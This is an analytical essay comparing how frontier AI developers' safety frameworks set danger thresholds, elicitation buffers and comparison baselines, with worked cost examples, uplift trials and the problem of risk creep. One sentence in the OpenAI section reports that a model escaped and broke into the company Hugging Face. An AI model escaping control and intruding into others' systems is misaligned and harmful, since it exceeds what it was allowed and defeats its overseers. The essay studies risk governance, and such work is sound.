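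Only that remaining factor of 1.5 was available to cover new enhancements during a training run. Anthropic later estimated informally that post-training enhancements had been equivalent to about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, three months of enhancements add a factor of about 1.3, so effective compute would grow by a factor of at most 5.3 between tests, just within the buffer of 6. A finished model just below the warning level would use up the full factor of 6 in about 20 months, without further training by the developer.

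A single discovery could use up the buffer much sooner. Davidson and colleagues found many enhancements worth more than a factor of 20, at least on the benchmarks that suited them. Testers had already applied the techniques they knew, so only new ones drew on the buffer, and nobody could predict how large a gain a new one would bring. The review nevertheless recommended buffers of this kind and cited Anthropic's as an example. It added that a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used and modified its model and could cut off a risky enhancement. A developer can do this only while it controls how the model is run, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

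Some of the margin came from the scoring. In the tests for autonomy, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily raise a 10% success rate. Testers could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, and were supposed to raise this budget to account for known improvements they hadn't yet implemented. Even a fixed $1,000 budget makes the test more thorough over time, since it buys more tokens as prices fall.

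The policy also said what Anthropic would do if it learned that its testers had failed to draw out a released model's full abilities and that the model met the warning level. It would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make full withdrawal unnecessary. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, then investigate and change the policy. None of these steps would have affected a stolen copy. The rule clearly applied to a poor test, but it is less clear that it applied to a sound test that a later invention had made outdated, as with the $100 million model in its second year.

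### What the 2024 revision changed

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with the expected efforts of adversaries and removed the sixfold buffer. Its testers would instead estimate informally how much further training and research might improve the results before the next round of testing. Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of testing was too immature for it to specify a precise buffer size.

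Under the new standard, a model should be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights or bypass the safeguards, so they tested versions of the model without safety training. At a minimum, they had to train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. Anthropic still left a margin for progress a thief might make in the months after a test, but it gave no figure and said this progress was very difficult to estimate.

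The 2024 wording was a better test for theft, because what a thief can do with a model doesn't depend on what its developer paid to train it. Under that wording, the $100 million model and its equally able $20 million successor get the same result on the same day. The revision also improved the policy by stating explicitly that assessments covered existing models as well as new ones, when needed. Another improvement was to put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

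Anthropic gave up a figure that a reviewer with access to the accounts could have held it to, by comparing spending on elicitation with 1% of the training cost. It is harder to judge whether testers have matched "expected efforts", because two testers who assume attackers have different budgets can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and both can claim to have followed the policy.

The 2023 policy didn't oblige Anthropic to publish its training costs, so the public couldn't have worked out the 1% allowance. Even if Anthropic spent the full allowance and found no dangerous capability, a more skilled team might have found one with the same money. On balance, dropping the 1% figure seems a small loss, since it precisely specified a quantity with no steady relation to what attackers can do. Anthropic could still have given the public something to check by publishing the budget, skills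 and time it assumed an attacker would have.

Dropping the buffer is harder to defend, because Anthropic also lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is a fair reason, since one good test may well reveal more than two hurried ones. But at a threefold gain per year, six months of enhancements add a factor of about 1.7. Combined with fourfold growth in training, the total is almost 7, which is more than the old buffer would have covered. By Anthropic's own rough estimate, the longer interval required a larger margin, but the new policy did not specify the margin's size. Anthropic used calendar time for this part of the schedule because it had no way to measure how much elicitation methods had improved.

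The July 2026 version doesn't restore the numbers. In it, Anthropic covers modified models under safeguards and recommends that developers argue attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or altered weights. For the more dangerous abilities, the argument should hold even against well-funded attackers. Each developer decides in its argument how much work to assume attackers would do on the stolen model.

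OpenAI calls one round of elicitation a lower bound on what a model can do, which agrees with Anthropic's 2023 statement that nobody can yet set a true upper limit on a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed a numerical margin, but dropped the margin a year later. OpenAI says that it includes the uncertainty in its assessments, but does not say how much to add for it.

The two companies differ more in what triggers a reassessment. OpenAI's examples of events that call for testing under its framework are all its own actions: a new frontier model, a markedly more capable agent, a change in release terms such as publishing the weights, or an update that brings unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI also presumes that a version it has fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the High threshold needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. *Audit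 the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* criticises developers' frameworks in general, arguing that they largely tie reassessment to events in training. Anthropic's regular risk reports are a partial exception, since they are due even if no one at the company has noticed a better scaffold built elsewhere.

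## OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" assistance means uplift, which OpenAI measures against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold uses this date instead of an allowance for effort like Anthropic's 1%.

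ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this baseline is close to the internet before chatbots, but some AI tools were already available. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 in 2021, and DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that July. OpenAI doesn't list the tools it has in mind, though these two probably wouldn't have helped a novice much.

The word "unlimited" makes the threshold harder to reach, because the imagined 2021 novice can read every paywalled journal and use every piece of specialist software, which few real novices could do. A model that only saves its user those fees gives no advantage by this standard.

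### The "net new" test

OpenAI mentions 2021 a second time, in its five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to head off, and it must be "net new" in scale, threat actor or cost compared with what existing tools allow without frontier AI.

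An attack needs to satisfy only one of the three comparisons to be net new. An attack that a criminal gang could already carry out on ten companies is net new if AI lets the gang attack ten thousand. It is also net new if AI lets a student carry out an attack that used to take a trained team.

OpenAI's cost comparison doesn't specify how large a saving has to be. Under a literal reading, a saving of one dollar would make a harm net new, though OpenAI presumably doesn't apply it that way.

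The date is also less precise here than in the High threshold. OpenAI refers to what people can "currently" do with existing tools, and then adds "e.g., available as of 2021". These two baselines were once roughly the same, but they now differ. Suppose an attack cost $1 million in 2021, better laboratory equipment has since cut that to $150,000, and a new model cuts it to $140,000. The attack is now $860,000 cheaper than in 2021 but only $10,000 cheaper than it would be today without AI, a saving that few people would call a new danger.

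Cost appears in the test for choosing dangers but not in the High threshold. If a novice could already have made a weapon with the tools of 2021 for $50,000, then on a strict reading, a model that lowers the price to $5,000 hasn't enabled anything. But the harm OpenAI lists beside the threshold is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and a lower price would surely raise both.

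### Whether the date is still in force

The April 2025 text appears to be current, although OpenAI was already rewriting it in August 2026. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting it because a model had escaped and broken into the AI company Hugging Face and because Astra was approaching the Critical level in cybersecurity, so biology was not the reason. OpenAI still linked to its April 2025 announcement when it classified Astra on September 1. In mid-November it classified its GPT-6.2 models by the same High and Critical levels. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, describes new safety cases and wider monitoring.

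OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It divides biological and chemical abilities into three tiers, and Tier 2 repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the comparison with the tools of 2021.

The tier below, Tier 1, has no date in its definition. It covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". When search engines answer with AI, a model could offer little advantage over them but still be a great help compared with the tools of 2021, so it would fit both tiers. OpenAI doesn't explain how to resolve such a case, though the higher tier would be the natural choice. The examples for Tier 2 also make the date less clear, since one of them is information that a non-specialist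 would struggle to find on the open internet, with no year given.

### Two fixed baselines at Anthropic

Anthropic first defined its baseline by type of tool. The 2023 policy left out other advanced AI systems to avoid a race to the bottom, according to a footnote. The baseline would still rise if search engines, textbooks and laboratory equipment improved. Anthropic later took 2023 as its reference point. This is a date, like OpenAI's 2021, but it excludes advanced AI less cleanly because GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023.

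The choice can matter a lot. As an example with invented figures, suppose 12% of novices succeed at some dangerous project when they have a new model and all of today's other tools.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed with the baseline tools | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10 points |
| Tools of 2023, including that year's chatbots | 3% | 9 points |
| Today's tools without advanced AI | 4% | 8 points |
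| Today's tools with rival AI models | 11% | 1 point |

The first three baselines give similar answers, and on each of them the model looks dangerous. Against its rivals it looks nearly harmless, although six times as many novices succeed with it as with the tools of 2021. The rivals' developers could use the same argument in return, because once two equally dangerous models are on sale, neither adds much to the other. Each developer can then skip the expensive safeguards by pointing to the other. This is the race to the bottom that Anthropic wanted to avoid, and a fixed date prevents it at the stage of classification, however cheap or numerous the rival models become. (The next section takes up developers who do count rival models, and the risk creep that can follow.)

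Rivals can still affect the safeguards OpenAI requires after it has classified a model. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the release happened and judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information supporting the claim that they are.

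OpenAI's rule might have the same outcome as a moving baseline, since in both cases a careless rival leads to weaker protection. But under OpenAI's rule, the model keeps its High label and the company has to announce that it has relaxed its protections. With a moving baseline, the developer would never have classified the model as dangerous, so it would have nothing to announce.

The Frontier Model Forum pointed out in its comparison of baselines that a 2021 baseline counts later ordinary progress in tools other than AI as uplift from the model. This progress accounts for 2 of the 10 points of uplift in the first row. Anthropic's 2023 exclusion avoids this error and still keeps rival models out of the baseline. It seems the better design in principle, though someone has to work out what novices could do today in a world without advanced AI.

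### The missing control group

Both kinds of baseline are hard to use in trials that measure uplift with people. A trial needs a control group that works without the model, and researchers in 2026 can't easily recruit people limited to the tools of 2021. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, many web pages contain AI-written text, and most volunteers have used chatbots for years.

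Let p_M be the share of people who succeed with the model, p_now the share who succeed in today's control group, and p_2021 the share who would have succeeded with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's threshold depends on the difference between the first and the last, which splits into two parts:

p_M − p_2021 = (p_M − p_now) + (p_now − p_2021).

A trial measures the first part, but nobody can observe the second. If AI answers leak into the control group's searches, p_now is higher than p_2021 and the trial understates the uplift that the threshold refers to. The trial could also overstate it, for example if people have lost the habit of patient searching or if the forums they relied on have emptied. If a trial finds no difference between its groups, the model might not help, or the control group might have had help from AI too.

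The study that came closest to a comparison with the tools of 2021 is one of the earliest, a trial with 100 participants that OpenAI published in January 2024. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. All participants wrote answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Google had not yet added AI answers to its main search results, so the control group's internet was still fairly similar to that of 2021.

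Later trials used stronger models and found larger effects on written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with basic internet access averaged 25% of the available marks, and the group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. In a separate trial on computer-based biology problems, novices worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

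### The laboratory trial

A person who has plans and answers still has to do much of the work of making a weapon by hand. The largest public trial of this hands-on work recruited 153 novices in 2025 to attempt a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises the results, which came out in February 2026. The organisers registered the design and statistical analysis in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

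Both groups could use websites, search engines and videos, and could read forums but not post in them. The control group could not use language models or ask people for help by email or chat. These rules made the comparison cleaner than most, but the baseline was a chatbot-free version of the 2025 internet that nobody outside the trial was using.

On the main measure, completing all the core tasks, about four novices with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. In a later statistical estimate that pooled the separate tasks, the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss as well as a large gain. Active Site also reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, but the same people attempted all of them, so a few unusually able participants could account for the lead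 on many steps.

| Trial | Control group | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 100 biologists and students | Internet of 2023 | GPT-4 | Small gains in accuracy, not significant |
| Anthropic, written acquisition plans | Basic internet access, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 63% of marks against 25% |
| Novices on computer-based problems | Internet only | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | About four times as accurate |
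| Active Site, 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet of 2025 without language models | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 5.2% against 6.6% on the main measure |

So few people finished in either group of the laboratory trial that it could have detected only a very large effect. Its result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless to novices. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The result is still evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Claude Opus 4 was available in the last three trials in the table, which suggests that the gap between their results comes more from the type of task than from the strength of the model.

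The trial also gives a rough estimate of how much C_M, the cost of causing a harm with a given model, could fall if fewer attempts failed. If an actor repeats a task until it works, the expected number of attempts is one divided by the success rate, so a success rate 1.4 times as high would save about 29% of the attempts. At the ends of the interval, the actor would need 35% more attempts or 62% fewer. In the earlier example of a $400,000 harm, everything except AI costs $360,000. If that $360,000 is proportional to the number of attempts, the total falls to about $297,000 at the central estimate and about $177,000 at the most favourable end of the interval, both still more than an actor with $100,000 could afford.

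The models in these trials are all more than a year old. Active Site recommends repeating such studies regularly because models improve and people become more skilled at using them. Each time, researchers will have to account for a control group that is further from the 2021 baseline.

### Test scores as a substitute

OpenAI mostly relies on automated tests. Before running them, it sets an indicative threshold for each test, a score that suggests a model may have reached the High or Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the scores along with any other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, including laboratory ones.

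A recent case shows that a model's score depends partly on the evaluator's judgement. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge about biological risk, when OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers to each question. The indicative threshold was 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, and the score rose to 85.0%. After this adjustment, the model was above the indicative threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI classified it as High. Astra scored 63.3% on the same test before any such adjustment, but it refused 29.2% of the questions, while Rosalind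 refused 9.4%.

A rival's release can't change a fixed mark on a fixed test, which is also the main advantage of a fixed date. The test is also much cheaper than a trial, and OpenAI can repeat it for every model. But a score of 80% doesn't directly measure how much a model helps novices or how it compares with the tools of 2021. A patient person with a good library could have answered some of these questions in 2021, and OpenAI would need to know how many before it could estimate uplift from the model's score. The laboratory trial suggests that there is a large gap between answering questions and doing the work. OpenAI acknowledged in the documentation for Rosalind that the tests measure particular abilities and don't fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

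In its governance framework, OpenAI adds that low scores on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but high scores don't establish that it has. When the company can't rule it out, it has sometimes, as a precaution, treated the model as having crossed the threshold. Only better evidence could remove that label, and such evidence may never be available because there is no practical way to reproduce the control group that the threshold calls for.

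### When every new model is High

OpenAI first applied the label in July 2025, as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and run code. OpenAI conceded in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted a blunter view from the time of the launch, that the idea that models only repeat what a search would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". This view compares models with present-day search, which is a stricter standard than the framework's.

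OpenAI has since applied the label across its product range. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High on the same precautionary grounds. In August 2026, when it gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model, it treated both models in the release, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in biology and chemistry. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, OpenAI stopped citing precaution and determined that both "meet" the threshold, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

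A critic can fairly say that the baseline is now so old that every model meets the threshold, so it no longer distinguishes between them. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra are sixteen months apart and have the same biological label. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on those for Critical, and neither change affected the classification. The problem may extend well beyond OpenAI. If the best open-weight models that run at home are a year or less behind the frontier, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, then models about as capable as ChatGPT agent may already be free to download, and the threshold would cover them too.

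The reply is that OpenAI designed the threshold to decide which models need safeguards, not to rank them. A model that gives a novice dangerous help doesn't become safer because other models give the same help. If OpenAI moved the comparison date from 2021 to 2025 so that fewer models counted as High, it could remove safeguards from models that were still as useful to a novice as before. The reply seems right on this point, because even if every new model crosses the threshold, each of them can still need safeguards.

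The reply is weaker against the Forum's point about progress outside AI. Eventually, a model could count as High even if it gave novices only information they could get from a good non-AI source. Biology probably hasn't reached that point, since the novices in the laboratory trial could use non-AI resources from the four years after 2021 and about 93% of them still failed. But the framework gives OpenAI no way to determine when biology has reached it.

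The more serious weakness is that the High category is too broad. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that it isn't clear whether a High model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the laboratory trial, a few novices finished the core tasks without AI. A model that raised the share who finished from 7% to 10% and one that raised it to 70% could both count as giving meaningful help, though the second would be far more dangerous. OpenAI could address this without changing the 2021 date by specifying how many more novices have to succeed.

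In practice, OpenAI now distinguishes between High models by their safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, but Astra is a general product that refuses many biological questions, while Rosalind answers more of them and is available only to organisations that OpenAI approves. Infobae reports that these organisations must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who gets access. This suits established laboratories better than independent researchers, who have to accept Astra's refusals.

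Any further warning about biology has to come from the Critical level, which has a separate set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI sets no baseline date for either ability. The first needs one because whether a model "enables" an expert depends on what the expert could have done without it, and by the time a model comes close to Critical, that expert will have been working with High models for years. The second hardly needs one, since it concerns what the model can do alone.

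## Comparison with today's tools at Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic compare a new model with the tools available in 2021 or 2023, which keeps rival AI models out of the comparison. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have instead compared a new model with what is available when they assess it. These three companies differ on what counts as available, judging by the framework passages that the Frontier Model Forum cited in June 2025.

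Microsoft is the most explicit. It considers the "marginal capability uplift" that a model may provide beyond currently available tools and information, and it counts open-weight models among those tools. Amazon looks for "material 'uplift'" beyond publicly available research or existing tools. It is unclear from Amazon's phrase whether another company's chatbot counts as an existing tool, though presumably it does. Neither phrase includes a figure for how much uplift is enough.

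A rival's model is available to an attacker only to the extent that it will help with an attack. Suppose a harm would cost $60,000 with a rival's model that never refused, but $900,000 if the attacker has to get around the model's safeguards. C_0, the cost without the new model, should use the $900,000 figure. With an open-weight model, the two figures are close together because anyone can train the refusals away. Microsoft therefore has good reason to single out open-weight models. A developer that ignored the safeguards on rivals' well-guarded models would understate its own model's uplift.

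### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to the new framework's change log, the main standard for deciding whether a model is High or Critical risk changed from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to". Both phrases describe a model's role in a threat scenario, a described route to a catastrophe. A model uniquely enables an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor", and substantially contributes to it if it is "a material factor".

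The old standard depends on what rivals have released. In the previous section's invented example, 12 of every 100 novices succeed with a new model, 11 with rival models, and 4 with today's tools but no advanced AI. The new model is essential for about one of the 12, since the other 11 could have used a rival model. But it is a material factor for about eight of the 12, because they would have failed without any advanced AI.

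Meta similarly changed which models it assesses. The 2025 framework covered models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equalled a rival's was out of scope. The 2026 framework also covers any model likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Any model whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations is covered regardless of what rivals have released.

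At the same time, Meta relaxed its responses to models that reach the upper levels. The response to a Critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". More models can now reach these levels, but Meta no longer blocks a model for reaching one if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

Meta says that it justifies each modification in the change log, but the log contains no reason for the new standard. Meta may have broadened the standard because it also changed what High means. If High still meant "Do not release", a standard as broad as "a material factor" could have kept many useful models off the market. Because High now means adding safeguards, Meta could still release those models.

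One part of Meta's Critical level still covers models whose deployment could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, if Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. A rival's release could mean that a model no longer meets this condition, but the model could still be rated High because of its contribution to the scenario.

Rival models also affect Meta's evidence, because the control group in its uplift studies has existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. By contrast, the "net new" test that Meta uses to select the outcomes it guards against leaves out all general-purpose AI. (OpenAI's criteria include a test of the same name, and OpenAI credits Meta's first framework as a partial source for those criteria.) In the novice example, an uplift study would find an uplift of one percentage point, and Meta's reviewers would have to decide whether a model with that result is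 a material factor.

The cyber scenarios add a third comparison, with the cost or time "feasible within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities". Elsewhere in the document, Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta is developing. Read literally, this baseline excludes only Meta's new model and still includes every rival's models, though Meta may well have meant to exclude all frontier models.

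| Framework | What the model is compared with | Are rival AI models included? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, as of June 2025 | Currently available tools and information | Yes, open-weight models at least |
| Amazon, as of June 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025, as the Forum summarises it | Existing tools and resources | Yes, other frontier models |
| Meta, 2026, choice of outcomes | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | No |
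| Meta, 2026, uplift studies | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Yes |
| Meta, 2026, cyber scenarios | The ecosystem without "Frontier AI" | Unclear |

Meta argues that thresholds based on outcomes should last because the catastrophes to prevent change less than the abilities of any one model. This is only partly true of Meta's own list, because its first cyber outcome is an attack that has become substantially easier or cheaper to carry out. That outcome depends on a comparison with a baseline cost, which someone has to choose.

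### The case for a moving baseline

The main argument is that safeguards achieve little if anyone can download an equally able model, because an attacker whom one developer turns away will use that model instead. The safeguards still burden everyone else just as much, including biologists and security engineers whose legitimate questions the guarded model refuses. A developer that uses such safeguards alone may also fall behind less careful rivals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard unless the whole industry adopts one.

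The argument depends on the two models being equally capable at the harmful task. Models with the same benchmark scores can differ a lot in how well they help a novice through a failed experiment, and only a direct comparison on that kind of work would show the difference. Some attackers may also not know about the free model or be unable to run it, so safeguards on the better-known product would stop some of them, though probably not the well-funded ones.

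The Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unconnected with AI. The previous section covered the case where ordinary tools get cheaper and a fixed baseline counts the saving as an effect of the model. Causing harm can also become more expensive. Suppose an actor with $100,000 could have caused some harm for $90,000 in 2021, but suppliers have since begun vetting their customers, which raises the cost to $300,000. A new model then provides a way around the vetting and brings the cost back to $90,000. On a strict 2021 baseline, the model has enabled nothing, because the actor could already have afforded the harm then. On a moving baseline, the model meets the threshold, which is surely right, since it has undone a working protection.

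So a moving baseline is stricter than a fixed one wherever defences have improved. In those cases, a developer that kept the tools of 2021 as its baseline would miss a real danger.

### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum objects to moving baselines because small additions to risk can accumulate. In what it calls risk creep, several models each add too little risk to count as "net new", but together they raise it considerably.

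Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI, and each new model cuts the cost by 20% compared with the previous model. A model crosses the threshold if it cuts the cost by at least 50%.

| Model | Cost of the attack | Cut from the previous model | Cut from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | $640,000 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | $512,000 | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | $409,600 | 20% | 59% |
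| 5 | $327,680 | 20% | 67% |

After five models the attack costs 67% less, but no model has crossed the threshold on the moving baseline. The fourth model crosses it if the reduction is measured from the fixed starting cost. Even if each of the five models cut the cost by 49%, bringing the attack down to about $35,000, every developer would have stayed within its policy.

A model below the threshold doesn't need the extra safeguards, so its developer can release it without them. Attackers can then use it, so it becomes part of the baseline for the next model. If every developer had added effective safeguards anyway, the baseline would have stayed at $1 million. The second model would have shown a cut of 36%, the third 49% and the fourth 59%, as in the last column.

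The result also depends on how often developers release models. A company that skipped the first three models and went straight to the fourth would cut the cost by 59% in one step and cross the threshold. A developer that released all four would end up with the same technology but never have to add safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models more often than ever, because advances in reasoning make new abilities possible with less training. If that is true across the industry, the steps are getting smaller, and fewer of them will cross a threshold measured from a moving baseline.

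When the five models come from five companies, each company can truthfully report that it made the attack only 20% cheaper, and no single company is responsible for the full 67% reduction in cost.

A defender of the moving baseline could reply that safeguards on the fourth model prevent only the last step, from $512,000 to $409,600, because the first three models are already in circulation. This is correct for the fourth model taken alone. But the fixed start also catches the fifth model and every later one, so if the safeguards hold, the attack goes on costing $512,000 instead of falling to $327,680 and then further. The benefit of the fixed start grows with each release, and an assessment of one model at a time can't show it. (A developer could also keep the moving baseline and add a limit on accumulated change, an option that the section on revising thresholds examines.)

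Risk creep mainly affects thresholds that measure a change, such as Amazon's "material" uplift. It is less of a problem for thresholds with a budget, like the cost model in the first section. If the actor has $100,000 and the cost of the attack keeps falling by 20% with each model, the attack costs about $107,000 with the tenth model and $86,000 with the eleventh. The eleventh model meets the threshold even on a moving baseline, because the actor can now afford the attack for the first time. If the developer safeguards that model well, it stays out of the baseline, and the twelfth model meets the threshold too. The protection lasts only as long as every developer whose model meets the threshold adds safeguards.

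### Clauses that lower the safeguards

Some developers let a rival's conduct affect a model's safeguards but not the threshold. The model keeps its classification, but its developer may apply weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's clause, described in the previous section, applies when a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards, but only if it judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

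The first condition is a test of marginal risk, so it can suffer from the same creep. If a rival's release has already raised the danger, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards may add little to it, and relaxing them again after another rival's release may also add little. The third condition sets a floor, but the least careful developer determines its height. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

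Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. One factor the group considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this step. A weak safeguard could therefore pass as sufficient because of what rivals have released, without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything.

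Under Google's provision, as the Forum quoted it in June 2025, Google may adjust its security level for a model that isn't meaningfully different from other widely available models which "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". OpenAI's clause instead applies when a rival's model is dangerous and poorly guarded. Google's condition is reasonable for frequent harms, which would soon show up. But a lack of demonstrated harm is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because a model could make one much more likely and still go years without causing any. Google also wrote that adopting its protocols at all may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, since some measures lose much of their social value if only one company applies them.

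Anthropic has rewritten its clause twice, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then keep its own safeguards more conservative than the other developer's and press the US government to regulate.

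Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if competitors did less. The February 2026 version starts from a lower level, and Anthropic goes higher if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It keeps its existing protections regardless of what competitors do. If all competitors are careless, the two policies could lead to similar safeguards. They differ when nobody acts, because the new policy never starts the demanding safeguards that the old one left in place.

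The 2026 version also has a commitment that works in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at comparable cost. This cost, too, can change while the wording stays the same, so when a protection becomes cheaper to copy, the commitment covers it without an amendment. Williams and Freund welcome the commitment as support for a "race to the top". None of the other clauses gives a developer a reason to improve on what it already does.

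Anthropic also added a check on marginal reasoning. If it decides to go ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to existing risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, must both approve the risk report. The reports have to assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. This requirement matters for risk creep because a report that gave only the 20% cut in the example would look reassuring, but it would not if it also included the $327,680 figure.

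According to Williams and Freund, before the 2026 revision Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, then relied on its old competitor clause to release models anyway. They think this would have given the company an incentive to argue that each increase in risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic instead dropped the commitment and explained why. Any developer with a moving baseline has the same incentive, because it wants to release its model and measures its own margin over the baseline.

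In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes that would increase protection. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports tougher safeguards for the later stages of training and more monitoring. The competitor clause is part of the framework that OpenAI was rewriting, so OpenAI may change or drop it. If OpenAI does use the clause, outsiders should be able to tell, because OpenAI has to acknowledge the adjustment. The Forum's account of Google's provision mentions no such duty.

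### One open-weight release

Any widely available model can lower a moving baseline, but an open-weight model does so permanently because nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs its own model can later add safeguards or withdraw the model, which raises the cost of misuse again.

Suppose causing a certain harm costs $1 million with the tools available in January. Three developers each have a model that would make it much cheaper, and all three have added safeguards because an actor with $100,000 could otherwise afford to cause the harm. In February, a fourth company publishes an open-weight model that lowers the cost to $90,000. The next table shows the results when the three developers reassess their models against February's tools, under a threshold defined by a budget and under one that requires a 50% cut in cost.

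| Cost with the guarded model, if unguarded | January, either threshold | February, $100,000 budget | February, 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | met | not met | not met (11% cut) |
| $60,000 | met | not met | not met (33% cut) |
| $30,000 | met | not met | met (67% cut) |

The three models haven't changed, but they all stop meeting the budget threshold at the same time. The $30,000 model would still make the harm affordable for many people who can't pay $90,000, and only the other threshold takes this into account. If its developer relaxed the safeguards because the budget threshold no longer applied, the baseline for the next developer's model would fall again, to $30,000.

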